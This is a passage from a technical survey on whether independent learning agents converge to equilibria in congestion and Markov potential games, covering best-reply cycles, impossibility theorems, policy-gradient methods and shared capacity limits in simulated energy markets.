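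A pure equilibrium still exists. Milchtaich's proof adds the agents one at a time. Each newcomer takes the resource that gives it the highest payoff. This may cause an agent already there to move to another resource, where it may displace another agent. No agent moves more than once per newcomer, so n agents reach an equilibrium in at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

When all the agents are already present, they may never reach an equilibrium. In Milchtaich's example, three agents share three servers. The costs here are his payoffs multiplied by −6, plus 5, which leaves every preference unchanged. Each agent's favourite server costs it 1 when used alone and 7 when shared with one other agent. Its second choice costs 3 alone and 6 when shared, and the remaining server always costs 65. From favourite to least favourite, agent 1 ranks the servers C, B, A, agent 2 ranks them A, C, B, and agent 3 ranks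 them B, A, C.

| Servers used by agents 1, 2 and 3 | Next move | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | Agent 1 to C | 3 to 1 |
| C, A, A | Agent 2 to C | 7 to 6 |
| C, C, A | Agent 3 to B | 3 to 1 |
| C, C, B | Agent 1 to B | 7 to 6 |
| B, C, B | Agent 2 to A | 3 to 1 |
| B, A, B | Agent 3 to A | 7 to 6 |

Each move is the best one available to the agent that makes it, and the sixth returns all the agents to their starting choices. The game therefore has no potential function, because its value would have to fall with each of the six moves and still end where it began.

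The game has two pure equilibria. Each agent is alone on its favourite server in C, A, B, with a loss of 1, and alone on its second choice in B, C, A, with a loss of 3. If each server has room for one agent, both equilibria are safe, but every arrangement in the cycle overloads a server. The agents' average loss over the cycle is 5. Agent 1 would have averaged 4 if it had stayed on C while the others moved as they did, so agents with low regret could not repeat this cycle indefinitely.

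The cycle also breaks easily. In each arrangement, two agents want to move, and the cycle continues only if the one in the table goes first. If the other goes first, the agents reach an equilibrium immediately. If a coin toss decides who moves each time, the chance that they are still cycling after ten moves is 1 in 1,024. Milchtaich proved more generally that some sequence of best replies leads from any arrangement to an equilibrium, so agents that move one at a time in random order reach one with probability 1. But his argument gives no useful limit on how long this takes with many agents, and it assumes that each agent knows the payoff it would get elsewhere.

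### Agents of different sizes

Agents can differ in size. For example, a large computing job takes up more of a server than a small one. If agents also differ in their preferences, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

In Milchtaich's example, agents of size 1, 2 and 3 each choose between server C and an alternative. He chose the payoffs so that agent 1 prefers C exactly when agent 3 is not there, agent 2 prefers C exactly when agent 1 is not there, and agent 3 prefers C exactly when agent 2 is not there. If agent 3 is on C, agent 1 should stay away, so agent 2 should use C, so agent 3 should leave. If agent 3 is off C, agent 1 should use C, so agent 2 should stay away, so agent 3 should return.

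Under best replies, the load on C goes through 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 and 3, then repeats indefinitely. A random order of moves doesn't break the cycle, because only one agent at a time can gain by moving. If C can safely carry a load of 4, it is overloaded once in every six moves.

Milchtaich also worked out which restrictions bring convergence back when agents move one at a time and each picks one resource.

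| Restriction | Agents of equal size | Agents of different sizes |
|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same cost functions | Improving moves always end | Improving moves always end |
| Only two resources | Improving moves always end | Improving moves always end |
| Only two agents | Best replies always end | Best replies always end |
| None | Best replies in random order end | A pure equilibrium may not exist |

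Suppose agents could cycle between two servers, A and B, and consider the move that makes B as crowded as it ever gets. The agent that made this move prefers B at its most crowded to A at its least crowded, so it never has a reason to go back to A. A cycle would require it to go back, so the agents cannot cycle.

Convergence also depends on how agents differ. An agent's fixed dislike of one resource doesn't prevent convergence when all agents are the same size. When sizes differ, *Congestion games with player-specific constants* shows that best replies can cycle, even with only three agents on three links. An operator relying on convergence therefore needs to know whether its users only prefer different resources or also react differently to crowding.

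### What no uncoupled rule can do

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that replacing best reply with a more sophisticated rule does not guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium if the rule is uncoupled, meaning that it ignores the other agents' payoff functions. An uncoupled rule may still respond to every agent's current strategy, which is much more information than bandit feedback provides.

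Their theorem assumes no randomness, no memory and continuous time, as stated earlier. It also requires that the rule be smooth and that small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. Such rules fail even in families of games where each game has just one equilibrium. The theorem holds whether or not the agents are selfish or even sensible, because the obstacle is that they don't know each other's payoffs.

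One of the proofs uses a game by James Jordan that has the same circular structure as Milchtaich's game with agents of different sizes. Three agents each choose left or right. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses left with probability ½.

If agent 3's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium changes only for agent 1, whose probability must move to a nearby value y to keep agent 3 indifferent. A rule that works in every game must therefore leave agent 1 at y in the changed game when the others are at ½. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at y in the original game, where its equilibrium probability is ½. This holds for every y close to ½, so agent 1 never corrects its own small errors while the others are at ½. By the same argument, neither do the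 other agents. Near the equilibrium, the growth rates of small disturbances add up to the sum of the agents' self-correction rates, which is zero. Disturbances die out only if all the growth rates are negative, which is impossible when their sum is zero.

The impossibility proof does not apply to potential games because it has to change one agent's payoffs without changing the others'. This can't be done in a congestion game with common costs, where a server that becomes slower for one agent becomes slower for everyone. As Hart and Mas-Colell point out, an agent that knows a game belongs to a special family can infer something about the others' payoffs. When agents react differently to crowding, one agent's payoffs can change separately, so this restriction no longer rules out the proof.

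### If agents know everything

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that there is a game in which no deterministic, continuous rule converges to the equilibria from every starting point, even if every agent knows all the payoffs. Convergence here requires that the agents stay put at any equilibrium. It also requires a measure of progress that falls whenever the agents are not at equilibrium and is constant across any connected set of equilibria.

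The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all possible strategies has no hole, so not every starting point can flow to the loop. If they all did, the space would have to have a hole like the loop's. In a preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis and colleagues extended a version of the result to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Their numerical work covers values of ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

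This result is narrow because games with a loop of equilibria are rare. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), by Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, emphasises that convergent rules exist for all other games. One such rule picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium, and computer scientists expect no fast general method for that. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule that works in all these games has steps that are hard to compute, unless finding equilibria is easy. They proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no such rule can have both steps and a measure of progress that are easy to compute. In congestion games with common costs, the potential is an easily computed measure of progress.

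### Random search and weaker equilibria

None of these impossibility results rules out randomness. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the random rules with two rounds of recall mentioned earlier converge to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 if one exists. They also cite a rule by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that keeps agents near an equilibrium most of the time, although the agents leave its neighbourhood infinitely often, and each departure could overload a shared resource.

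Random search is also slow. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) counts how many bits agents must exchange to find an equilibrium when each starts out knowing only its own payoffs. In the worst case, with n agents and two actions each, finding a pure equilibrium takes on the order of 2ⁿ bits, and therefore at least about 2ⁿ/n rounds. For 30 agents that is roughly 36 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The number of bits is still exponential in games where every sequence of improving moves eventually ends. Agents in this model communicate through their actions, so on a real resource every message would also add load.

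A correlated equilibrium is much easier to reach. It is a weaker kind of equilibrium in which agents receive signals before they act and none gains by departing from its signal. Hart and Mansour showed that the number of bits needed to reach one grows only polynomially with the number of agents. It can also be safer than a mixed Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in the game with two servers, a random draw in each round sends one agent to B and the other two to A. No agent gains by disobeying, and server A never has more than two users. When the agents randomise separately, all three choose A in 58% of rounds. But independent learners won't necessarily arrive at this arrangement. Milionis and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for low-regret agents concern a still weaker kind of correlated equilibrium and describe only behaviour averaged over time.

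The exponential bound also covers games where payoffs depend on exactly who does what. Crowding is simpler because, in Milchtaich's model with agents of equal size, an agent's preferences consist of one number for each resource and each possible load. Thirty agents sharing three servers could describe all their preferences with 2,700 numbers, and his procedure of adding agents one at a time would then find a pure equilibrium in at most 465 steps. However, the agents would have to give up their privacy, and one might get a better server by misreporting its preferences.

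## Policy gradient learning when crowding changes the state of the system

In the games so far, crowding affects costs only in the current round, but it can also have lasting effects. A transformer that carries too much current stays hot after the load drops, and a server that receives too many jobs starts the next round with a backlog. A Markov game models these effects with a state that the agents see before they act. The next state depends on the current one and on all the agents' actions.

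### Eight agents, four facilities and two states

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, introduced a small benchmark that later studies have reused. In every round, each of eight agents picks one of four facilities, A, B, C or D. The system is in either a "safe" state or a "distancing" state. If n_k agents are at facility k, each of them receives

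- w_k · n_k in the safe state
- w_k · n_k − c in the distancing state

Facility D has the highest weight w_k and facility A the lowest. The penalty c is large. The system moves from safe to distancing if more than four agents pick the same facility. It returns to safe only when no facility has more than two agents, which means exactly two at each.

Within each state, an agent earns more when more agents share its facility, the opposite of what happens on a road. Each state is still a congestion game, because Rosenthal's potential doesn't require payoffs to fall as load rises. Crowding hurts agents only by changing the state.

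Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If four agents use C and four use D, those on C earn 12 each, those on D earn 16 each, and the system stays safe. An agent on C could earn 20 by moving to D, a gain of 8, but a fifth agent on D triggers the distancing state. If everyone then spreads out, the agent that moved earns at most 8 − c in the next round instead of 12. Moving therefore leaves it worse off overall if c is above about 4.

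The game also has a much worse Nash equilibrium, in which all eight agents pick D in both states. Each agent then earns 32 − c from the second round on. An agent that leaves D earns at most 3 − c, and it cannot restore the safe state because the other seven are still crowding D. No agent gains by leaving, however large c is. With c = 100, D would stay overloaded and every agent would lose 68 per round.

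### Why a congestion game in every state is not enough

An agent's value V_i is its expected total future reward, with a reward t rounds ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is 0.99 in the benchmark. A Markov potential game has a single function Φ such that, for every agent i and every starting state,

V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i)

Here π_i and π_i′ are two policies for agent i, and π_−i stands for the other agents' policies. Rosenthal's potential has the same property for single moves, but this potential must account for changes in whole policies and their long-run effects.

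Leonardos and colleagues give an example of a game that has a potential in every state but not overall. Agent 1 earns 2 per round in the first state and nothing in the second, and the reverse is true for agent 2. Their actions don't affect these rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the system stays in its current state if the agents choose the same action and switches if they choose different ones. In the first state, agent 1 therefore wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ, and in the second state these preferences swap. This is matching pennies played over the state, so it has no equilibrium in which both agents act without randomizing. Every Markov potential game has at least one such equilibrium, so this game can't be a Markov potential game.

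If every state is a potential game, either of two further conditions is enough to make the whole game a potential game too. The first, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists, is that the agents' actions don't affect the state. The second is that an agent can't influence the part of its reward that depends only on what the others do. An agent can never do this in a one-round game, but it may be able to in a Markov game, because it can change the state and the others may act differently in the new one. The second condition holds, for example, when all agents receive the same reward.

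The benchmark is not a Markov potential game. If it were, the gains and losses of the agents changing policy would sum to zero over any series of changes that ends where it began. Suppose six of the agents split evenly between C and D in the safe state and all pick D in the distancing state. In the distancing state, agent 1 picks D and agent 2 picks A. In the safe state, both start on A and then change policy one at a time, as follows.

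| Change in safe-state policy | Mover's gain in the first round | Mover's gain in each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from A to D | 14 | 14 |
| Agent 2 from A to D | 19 | −c |
| Agent 1 from D to A | −19 | c − 27 |
| Agent 2 from D to A | −14 | −14 |
| Sum | 0 | −27 |

The first column sums to zero because each state is a congestion game. The second column doesn't sum to zero because when both agents pick D, they trigger the distancing state, where agent 1 earns 27 more than agent 2 in every round. Other positive weights in the same order also give a negative sum. The convergence theorem for Markov potential games therefore doesn't cover the benchmark, even though the same paper presents both.

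### Independent policy gradient

In independent policy gradient, each agent keeps a probability for every action in every state. All agents update at the same time:

1. Each agent works out how much its own value would change if it raised each probability slightly while the others kept their policies. These rates of change form its gradient.
2. It adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size η, to its probabilities.
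3. It replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

For example, an agent that chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5 might add 0.04 to one probability and 0.02 to the other. The results, 0.54 and 0.52, add up to 1.06, so the agent subtracts 0.03 from each and ends with 0.51 and 0.49.

In a Markov potential game, each agent's gradient is also the gradient of Φ with respect to that agent's policy. The agents' separate steps therefore combine into a single uphill step on Φ. Leonardos and colleagues prove that with n agents, at most A actions each and

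η = (1 − γ)³ / (2nγA)

The potential Φ never falls, even though all agents update their policies at once. Since Φ cannot rise forever, the agents must eventually take a very small step. At that point, no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy, because when the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. In such a problem, a policy is optimal if no small change improves it.

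The theorem guarantees that the agents come within ε of a Nash equilibrium at least once in

T = 16nγD²SAΦ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

updates. S is the number of states and Φ_max bounds the potential. D measures how much more often some policy visits a state than the starting distribution would suggest. For a game of the benchmark's size, with ε = 0.1 and both D and Φ_max set to 1, T is about 10¹⁵. The step size is about 0.000000016.

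These figures assume exact gradients. If agents estimate them from sampled play, the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, and the step size for the same example falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each agent must also act at random in a fraction ε² of rounds, which is 1% in this example. If the agents had learned the 4–4 split, these random choices alone would put a fifth agent on C or D in about 2% of rounds.

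### What the eight agents learned

Leonardos and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, more than 6,000 times the theorem's step size for exact gradients. The agents estimated their gradients from batches of 20 episodes of 20 rounds each. In all ten runs, they learned to split 4–4 between C and D in the safe state and to put two agents on each facility in the distancing state. They reached the same outcome when each agent had its own rate between 0.00005 and 0.0005, and did so faster because some took larger steps. At larger rates, such as 0.001, the agents did not consistently converge. Large steps also kept drivers from settling on the two parallel roads.

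Variations on the benchmark gave similar results. When the penalty differed between facilities, learning took longer but led to the same policies. Sixteen agents with five facilities also converged in every run. In another test, the system sometimes entered or stayed in the distancing state at random. The agents still converged, but when there was more randomness, they spent many updates near an equilibrium before reaching it.

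The agents learned to give up an immediate gain because taking it would lead to larger losses later. In this respect the benchmark is harder than a road, where delays already lead drivers to spread out. It is easier in other ways, because the penalty falls on the agents that cause the crowding, it starts in the next round, every agent can see the state, and the damage ends as soon as they spread out. The experiment is good evidence that independent learners can respect a limit when exceeding it soon hurts them. It doesn't test a limit whose violation mainly harms someone else, such as the owner of the transformer.

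It also doesn't show that learning is safe. If all eight agents chose facilities uniformly at random, then in each round they would leave the safe state with probability 11% and return to it with probability 4%, so they would spend about 74% of rounds in the distancing state. The study plots how far the agents' policies are from their final ones, so readers can't tell how many crowded rounds occurred during learning.

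None of the ten runs ended with everyone on D, but no theorem rules out that outcome. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how bad the equilibria of Markov potential games can be and which ones learners tend to reach.

### Faster rates and weaker information

Natural policy gradient changes how agents turn their estimates into new probabilities. Each agent multiplies the probability of an action by

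exp(η × advantage / (1 − γ))

and rescales. The advantage is how much better the action is in the long run than the agent's current policy. This is the exponential version of multiplicative weights, with long-run advantage in place of the latest cost.

Earlier work showed that independent natural policy gradient needs on the order of 1/ε² updates to get within ε of equilibrium in Markov potential games. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring all other factors. The result also covers the average gap from equilibrium over all updates, not just the gap at a single update.

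The faster rate holds only if agents know their advantages exactly and the points where learning could stop are isolated from one another. The bound also divides by δ, the smallest margin by which an agent's best action beats its second-best. In the benchmark with weights 1 to 4, δ can be close to zero because an agent on C can be almost indifferent to moving to D when c is only just above 4. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that δ is zero in some games, though it settled at a positive value in a simulated game with random rewards. When they reran the benchmark, natural policy gradient approached equilibrium faster than the other methods they tested.

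Agents that see only their own payoffs would struggle to compute exact advantages. The newest result, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026), drops this requirement. Each agent sees only the state, its own action and its own cost. After every round, it updates its policy for the state it has just visited, and the system never resets. With high probability, the average amount an agent could gain by deviating falls as T^(−2/15) over T rounds, apart from some fixed errors. Ignoring constants, reducing this gain to 0.1 takes about 32 million rounds, or a year at one round per second. Halving it takes 181 times as many rounds.

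The game's potential also need only be approximate, matching each agent's change in value to within an error α. But another fixed error depends on δ_P, the most that one agent can change the probabilities of the next state by switching actions. δ_P is small when many agents each contribute a little to a gradual process. In one application, job owners choose among machines whose condition depends only weakly on how many jobs they receive. Cui and colleagues had already studied games of this kind, but their method required central computation and repeated resets.

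This result is weakest when the system has a hard threshold. If one extra agent is certain to tip the system into another state, δ_P is 1, its highest value. Adding more agents doesn't lower δ_P, because it is defined by the worst case, in which the load is already at the limit. The benchmark has such a threshold, so with γ = 0.99 and rewards scaled between 0 and 1, one error term in Etesami's analysis is about a million times a constant, while no agent could gain more than 100 by deviating.

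### Agents that cannot see the whole state

All these methods assume that every agent sees the full state. In practice, a user may not know how hot a transformer is or how long a server's queue is. An agent that sees only noisy signals may need its entire history to choose well, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves convergence for a special case in which each agent has its own local state, such as the number of packets waiting on its device. This state changes independently of what the other agents do. Agents affect one another only through their rewards, which must come from a potential game in every round.

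They also assume filter stability, which means that old information fades. Suppose two agents with different beliefs about the same hidden state take the same action and make the same observation. After each such round, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a factor of 1 − ρ. An agent can then base its decisions on only the last m observations and the actions between them. Over a game of H rounds, this changes its value by at most

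4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

Each agent treats each such window of history as if it were a state and estimates the window's rewards and transitions. Otherwise it learns much like the separate learners of Cui and colleagues, keeping its policy fixed for many episodes before each update. The agents again need a common timetable and must all run the same algorithm.

The number of samples this takes is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The exponent in the bound grows with log(1/ε), so each gain in accuracy requires increasingly many samples. But the number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem again guarantees only that the agents come close to equilibrium at least once, and it assumes that they visit the relevant histories often enough.

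Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on two users who share a radio channel for six rounds. Each user's queue is empty or holds one packet, and the user chooses whether to wait or transmit. A user's reward rises by 0.3 for transmitting a queued packet, falls by 0.15 for every transmission, and falls by 0.35 if both users transmit at once. A user's signal about its own queue is correct only 55% of the time. Within about 20 updates, the possible gain from deviating fell by a factor of 10 to 100. It then levelled off, at a lower value when the window was longer.

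Each update used 100,000 episodes of six rounds, so those 20 updates took 12 million rounds of play. Even so, the algorithm did much better than the theory guarantees. In this game ρ is only about 0.004, so the formula would require a window of about 1,800 rounds to keep the error below 0.1, which is far longer than an episode.

### Which assumptions fit shared infrastructure

The assumption of independent local states suits home batteries better than shared hardware. A household's battery level depends on its own charging and use, while the price it pays depends on everyone. Jordan and Kamgarpour also give wireless networks as an example, but this is less convincing. In their experiment, a transmitted packet gets through with probability 0.8 even if the other user is transmitting. On a real channel, a collision can destroy both packets, so each user's queue depends on what the other does.

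The same problem arises with any resource that crowding can damage or slow down.

| Example | What changes the state | Closest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A road in changing weather | Nothing the drivers do | Markov potential game, if all drivers face the same delays |
| Home batteries in a shared market | Each household's own charging | Independent local states, if the prices give a potential game |
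| Machines that wear slightly faster under load | All users, each only a little | Etesami's approximate potential |
| A transformer that shuts off above a fixed load | All users, and sometimes one extra user | None of these |

Safety matters most for the transformer, which is also the case closest to the benchmark of Leonardos and colleagues. For such resources, the evidence that independent learners settle safely comes from simulations, not from the theorems.

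Filter stability can also fail where it would be most useful, because it requires fairly noisy observations and a state whose past gradually stops affecting it. A transformer's temperature may behave this way, but a fuse stays blown until someone replaces it. Jordan and Kamgarpour found the same difficulty in a second experiment, where two robots moved through a grid and stayed at their goal once they reached it. An agent that was certain a robot had arrived would never revise that belief, so different beliefs did not reliably converge.

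An operator could restore the potential by giving every agent the same reward, such as the negative of the total cost to all users. The game would then be a Markov potential game however crowding changed the state, provided the agents could see the state. But the agents would no longer be pursuing their own payoffs, and the operator would have to know everyone's costs to calculate the reward. The agents could also settle at a poor equilibrium. For example, everyone staying on D would still be an equilibrium in the benchmark with c = 100, because one agent leaving would lower the total reward without bringing back the safe state.

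## An energy market with a hard grid limit

The eight agents in the benchmark of Leonardos and colleagues learned to respect a limit because their reward soon fell when they exceeded it. Another approach is to write the limit into the rules of the game. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) tests this approach on a simulated market where small electricity producers sell power to a grid with limited capacity.

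### Sellers, states and the limit

The market has two, four or eight sellers. In each round, every seller sees the state of the grid, a number from 0 (high demand) to 4 (low demand), and offers between zero and four units of power. It earns

own sales × (2 − 0.25 × total sales)

minus an amount that rises by a quarter with each step towards low demand. Each extra unit lowers the price for everyone, much as an extra driver slows everyone on a road. The next state usually depends on total sales minus a random number that stands for the weather, so heavy selling tends to leave demand low. In one round in ten, the random number alone sets the next state.

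The limit is an expected total of 16 units across all sellers over a ten-round episode. Without it, and ignoring the state-dependent part of the reward, two sellers would settle on a combined five or six units per round, or 50 to 60 per episode. With the limit, markets of all three sizes approached an equilibrium and met the limit on average across ten runs. Each run took 1.2 million rounds with two sellers and 2.4 million with eight.

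The limit in this market applies to an expected total, so it would suit a fuel budget better than a cable that can be overloaded in a single round. Suppose two sellers each offer four units with probability 0.2 in every round. Their expected total per episode is exactly 16, but in 4% of rounds they offer eight units at once. If the cable can carry only five, they overload it at least once in about a third of all episodes.

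### Many equilibria, some very unequal

At a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by a switch that keeps the shared limit satisfied. Let C be the set of joint strategies that respect the limit. A joint strategy x in C is such an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative x_i′ that keeps (x_i′, x_−i) in C,

u_i(x_i′, x_−i) ≤ u_i(x)

where u_i is agent i's payoff. The economist Gérard Debreu introduced games of this kind in 1952. As Jordan and Kamgarpour point out, his existence proof assumed that each player always has a permitted move, which fails if the others have already exceeded the limit by themselves. In 1965 J. B. Rosen proved existence without that assumption for shared limits, provided that the permitted strategies form a convex set.

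Suppose two sellers share a cable that carries one unit, and each earns 1 per unit sold. Every split that fills the cable is an equilibrium, including 0.5–0.5, 0.9–0.1 and 1–0. At 1–0 the second seller earns nothing, but it isn't permitted to sell because any sale would exceed the limit. If the second seller could earn 3 per unit, 1–0 would still be an equilibrium, with total earnings of 1 when 3 is possible. The price of anarchy has no upper bound here, because the second seller's earnings per unit could be arbitrarily high.

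Learning speed can decide who gets the capacity. If the sellers start at zero and raise their sales by 0.03 and 0.01 per round, they fill the cable after 25 rounds, with the faster seller at 0.75 and the slower one at 0.25. The slower seller cannot catch up, because the faster one has no reason to sell less.

None of these splits is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since either seller would gain by selling more if it could. The definition assumes that something prevents this, such as a device that cuts off the excess or an algorithm that every seller follows.

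### Why a price on overload can fail

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) combines shared limits with changing states. A constrained Markov potential game is a Markov potential game with a limit on the expected total of one or more quantities, such as units sold. The permitted joint policy with the highest potential is always a generalised Nash equilibrium, because any permitted switch that helped one agent would also raise the potential. But the agents usually don't know the potential, so they can't maximise it directly.

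The usual remedy is the Lagrangian method, which gives agents a penalty λ for each unit of the cost. The penalty rises while the total cost is above the ceiling and falls while it is below. At any fixed penalty, the game is again an ordinary Markov potential game, so independent policy gradient would work. For a single agent, strong duality holds, meaning that the best value under the ceiling equals the value of this penalized problem. Alatur and colleagues proved that strong duality can fail with two agents.

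In a version of the energy market example, two generators each run at low or high output. Each earns 3 if both run low, 2 if they differ and 4 if both run high. Running high together overloads the line, and the limit allows this in at most half of all rounds. If the generators randomise separately, they do best when each runs high with a probability of about 71%, which earns each of them 3.09 on average.

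At price λ, running high together is worth 4 − λ and running low together is worth 3. If λ is below 1, the generators do best by always running high, which overloads the line in every round. If λ is above 1, they do best by always running low. At exactly 1, both choices are equally good, so the price doesn't steer them to the safe one. Generators that act separately also have no shared signal to coordinate them. A coin toss that both could see would solve the problem by sending them both high or both low, for an average of 3.5, which is also the value the Lagrangian calculation gives.

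Alatur and colleagues found the same failure in a small grid world, where two agents had to keep their expected number of collisions below 0.1. In one solution to the Lagrangian problem, the agents collided every time.

### Taking turns

Their own algorithm avoids the problem by letting only one agent change at a time:

1. The agents start from a joint policy that respects the limit.
2. Each agent works out its best permitted policy while the others keep theirs fixed. This is a single-agent problem, for which pricing works.
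3. The agents compare their possible gains, and only the one with the largest gain switches.
4. They repeat this until no agent can gain more than a small amount.

Every switch raises the potential, which is bounded, so the process must end. With eight agents, ten rounds per episode, rewards between 0 and 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, it ends after at most 1,600 repetitions.

Every policy the agents adopt must respect the limit, because the process could otherwise get stuck at one that doesn't. If the agents don't know how the environment behaves, a version with safe exploration also keeps the policies they try within the limit in expectation, with high probability. This version requires each agent to have a policy that stays below the limit by some margin whenever its turn comes. The number of samples grows as H¹⁰/ε⁵, where H is the number of rounds per episode and ε is the accuracy. With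 H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this term alone is 10¹⁵.

Taking turns can also produce the most unequal result. If the two sellers start at zero, whichever switches first takes the whole cable, and the process ends at 1–0. Letting the seller with the largest gain switch first favours the one that values the capacity most, but this relies on sellers' reports of their private payoffs, so a seller can go first by exaggerating its gain.

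Alatur and colleagues also tested the method on a two-round version of the benchmark with eight agents and four facilities. The agents reached an equilibrium, but the test is weak evidence of safety because the expected cost cannot exceed the limit of 0.5, whatever the agents do. The system starts in the unsafe state half the time, and agents can incur the cost only in that state and at most once.

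### Learning at the same time

The algorithm of Jordan and colleagues lets all agents update at once. It breaks the problem into a series of small steps, called proximal steps because each new policy has to stay close to the last. The paper treats rewards as costs, so the agents try to lower the potential Φ. If π_t is the current joint policy and V(π) the expected total supply under policy π, the next policy should minimise

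Φ(π) + ‖π − π_t‖²/(2η)

subject to

V(π) + ‖π − π_t‖²/(2η) + β ≤ α

where α is the limit, β a safety margin and η a step size. Both Φ and V can have many separate low points. With a small enough η, the distance penalty turns each of them into a simple bowl, so the small problem has only one solution.

The distance penalty also tightens the limit, which is why the second formula is called a regularised constraint. If the penalty is 2 and β is 0.5, the new policy may supply at most 13.5 units instead of 16. As the policies settle, the penalty shrinks and almost the whole allowance becomes available.

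The agents solve each small problem approximately, as follows:

1. They play a batch of episodes and estimate the total supply.
2. If the estimate is within the limit, allowing for the margin and a tolerance that shrinks over time, each agent changes its policy to raise its own reward.
3. If not, each agent changes its policy to reduce the total supply.
4. In both cases, each agent also moves part of the way back towards its policy from the start of the proximal step.
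5. After a fixed number of repetitions, all agents return to their policies from one randomly chosen repetition in the second half, picked from those that passed the test.

As in independent policy gradient, the agents' separate updates add up to one update of the whole group. This holds because the distance penalty is a sum of one term per agent, and because all agents see the same total and so switch between improving rewards and meeting the limit at the same time.

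An agent never sees the others' actions, policies or rewards. However, every agent needs:

- the state of the grid, and its own actions and rewards
- the total supply in every round
- the limit, the margin, the step sizes and the timetable
- its part of a joint starting policy that respects the limit
- the random number that selects the repetition in the fifth step
- the assurance that all the others run the same algorithm.

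A safe start is easy in this market because every seller can begin by selling almost nothing. When there are two sellers, each can subtract its own sales from the total supply to learn exactly what the other sold.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the policies adopted after a proximal step is, in expectation, close to a generalised Nash equilibrium. It assumes that the small problems always leave some room below the limit. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 128 times as many samples. In the market experiment, the agents skipped the random choice and kept their policies from the last repetition, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran.

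The policies that agents adopt keep the expected load within the limit, but Jordan and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the policies tried in between may not. Their log-barrier method, described earlier, avoids this problem, but only in games without changing states. In their routing test, five players kept the flow below 2.7 units on one link and 7 on the other throughout. A strategy in that test is an amount of flow, so the guarantee covers the actual load. When agents choose at random among fixed actions, it covers only the expected load, so the two sellers who occasionally offer eight units at once would still count as within the limit.

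### A return to pricing

*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) returns to the Lagrangian method in its primal-dual form. In each of T iterations, the agents find an approximate equilibrium at the current price, with error ε. The price then rises or falls according to how far they are above or below the shared limit. The agents don't need a safe starting policy.

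The algorithm outputs one of its T joint policies at random, choosing the policy from iteration t with probability proportional to log(t + 1). The ten-thousandth policy is therefore about twice as likely to be chosen as the hundredth. For the randomly drawn policy, the paper bounds the value gap, which is how much an agent could gain by a permitted switch, and the constraint violation, which is how far the expected cost exceeds the limit. With equal weights, both bounds are of order ε + 1/√T. The logarithmic weights divide the 1/√T term by log T.

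These bounds depend on strong duality, which Feng and colleagues derive from a Slater condition. The condition requires each agent to be able to bring the expected cost below the limit by some margin on its own, whatever the others do. The two generators satisfy this, because either can prevent every overload by running low. But their best separate policies earn 3.09, while the Lagrangian value is 3.5, so strong duality fails and the theorem cannot hold as stated. Its proof assumes that the set of possible outcomes is convex, which is true when the generators randomise using a shared coin but not when they randomise separately.

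The bound on constraint violation fails in the same example. The price can stay near 1 while the generators alternate between always running high and always running low. The average over all iterations is then at the limit, but a policy drawn at random has about a 50% chance of being one that overloads the line in every round. The logarithmic weights barely change this, because neighbouring iterations have almost the same weight.

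The energy market doesn't satisfy the Slater condition, because a single seller can offer 40 units over ten rounds, and the others cannot bring the total back to 16 even by selling nothing. The condition also fails for most shared capacity where loads add up and one user can fill it.

### Deciding who gives way

The methods so far leave the division of capacity to chance, speed or the starting point. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, made it an explicit choice. There is one price λ for the shared cost, but each of N agents has a share ρ_i of the responsibility, and the shares add up to 1. Agent i then learns from

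own reward − N · λ · ρ_i · shared cost

With equal shares, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

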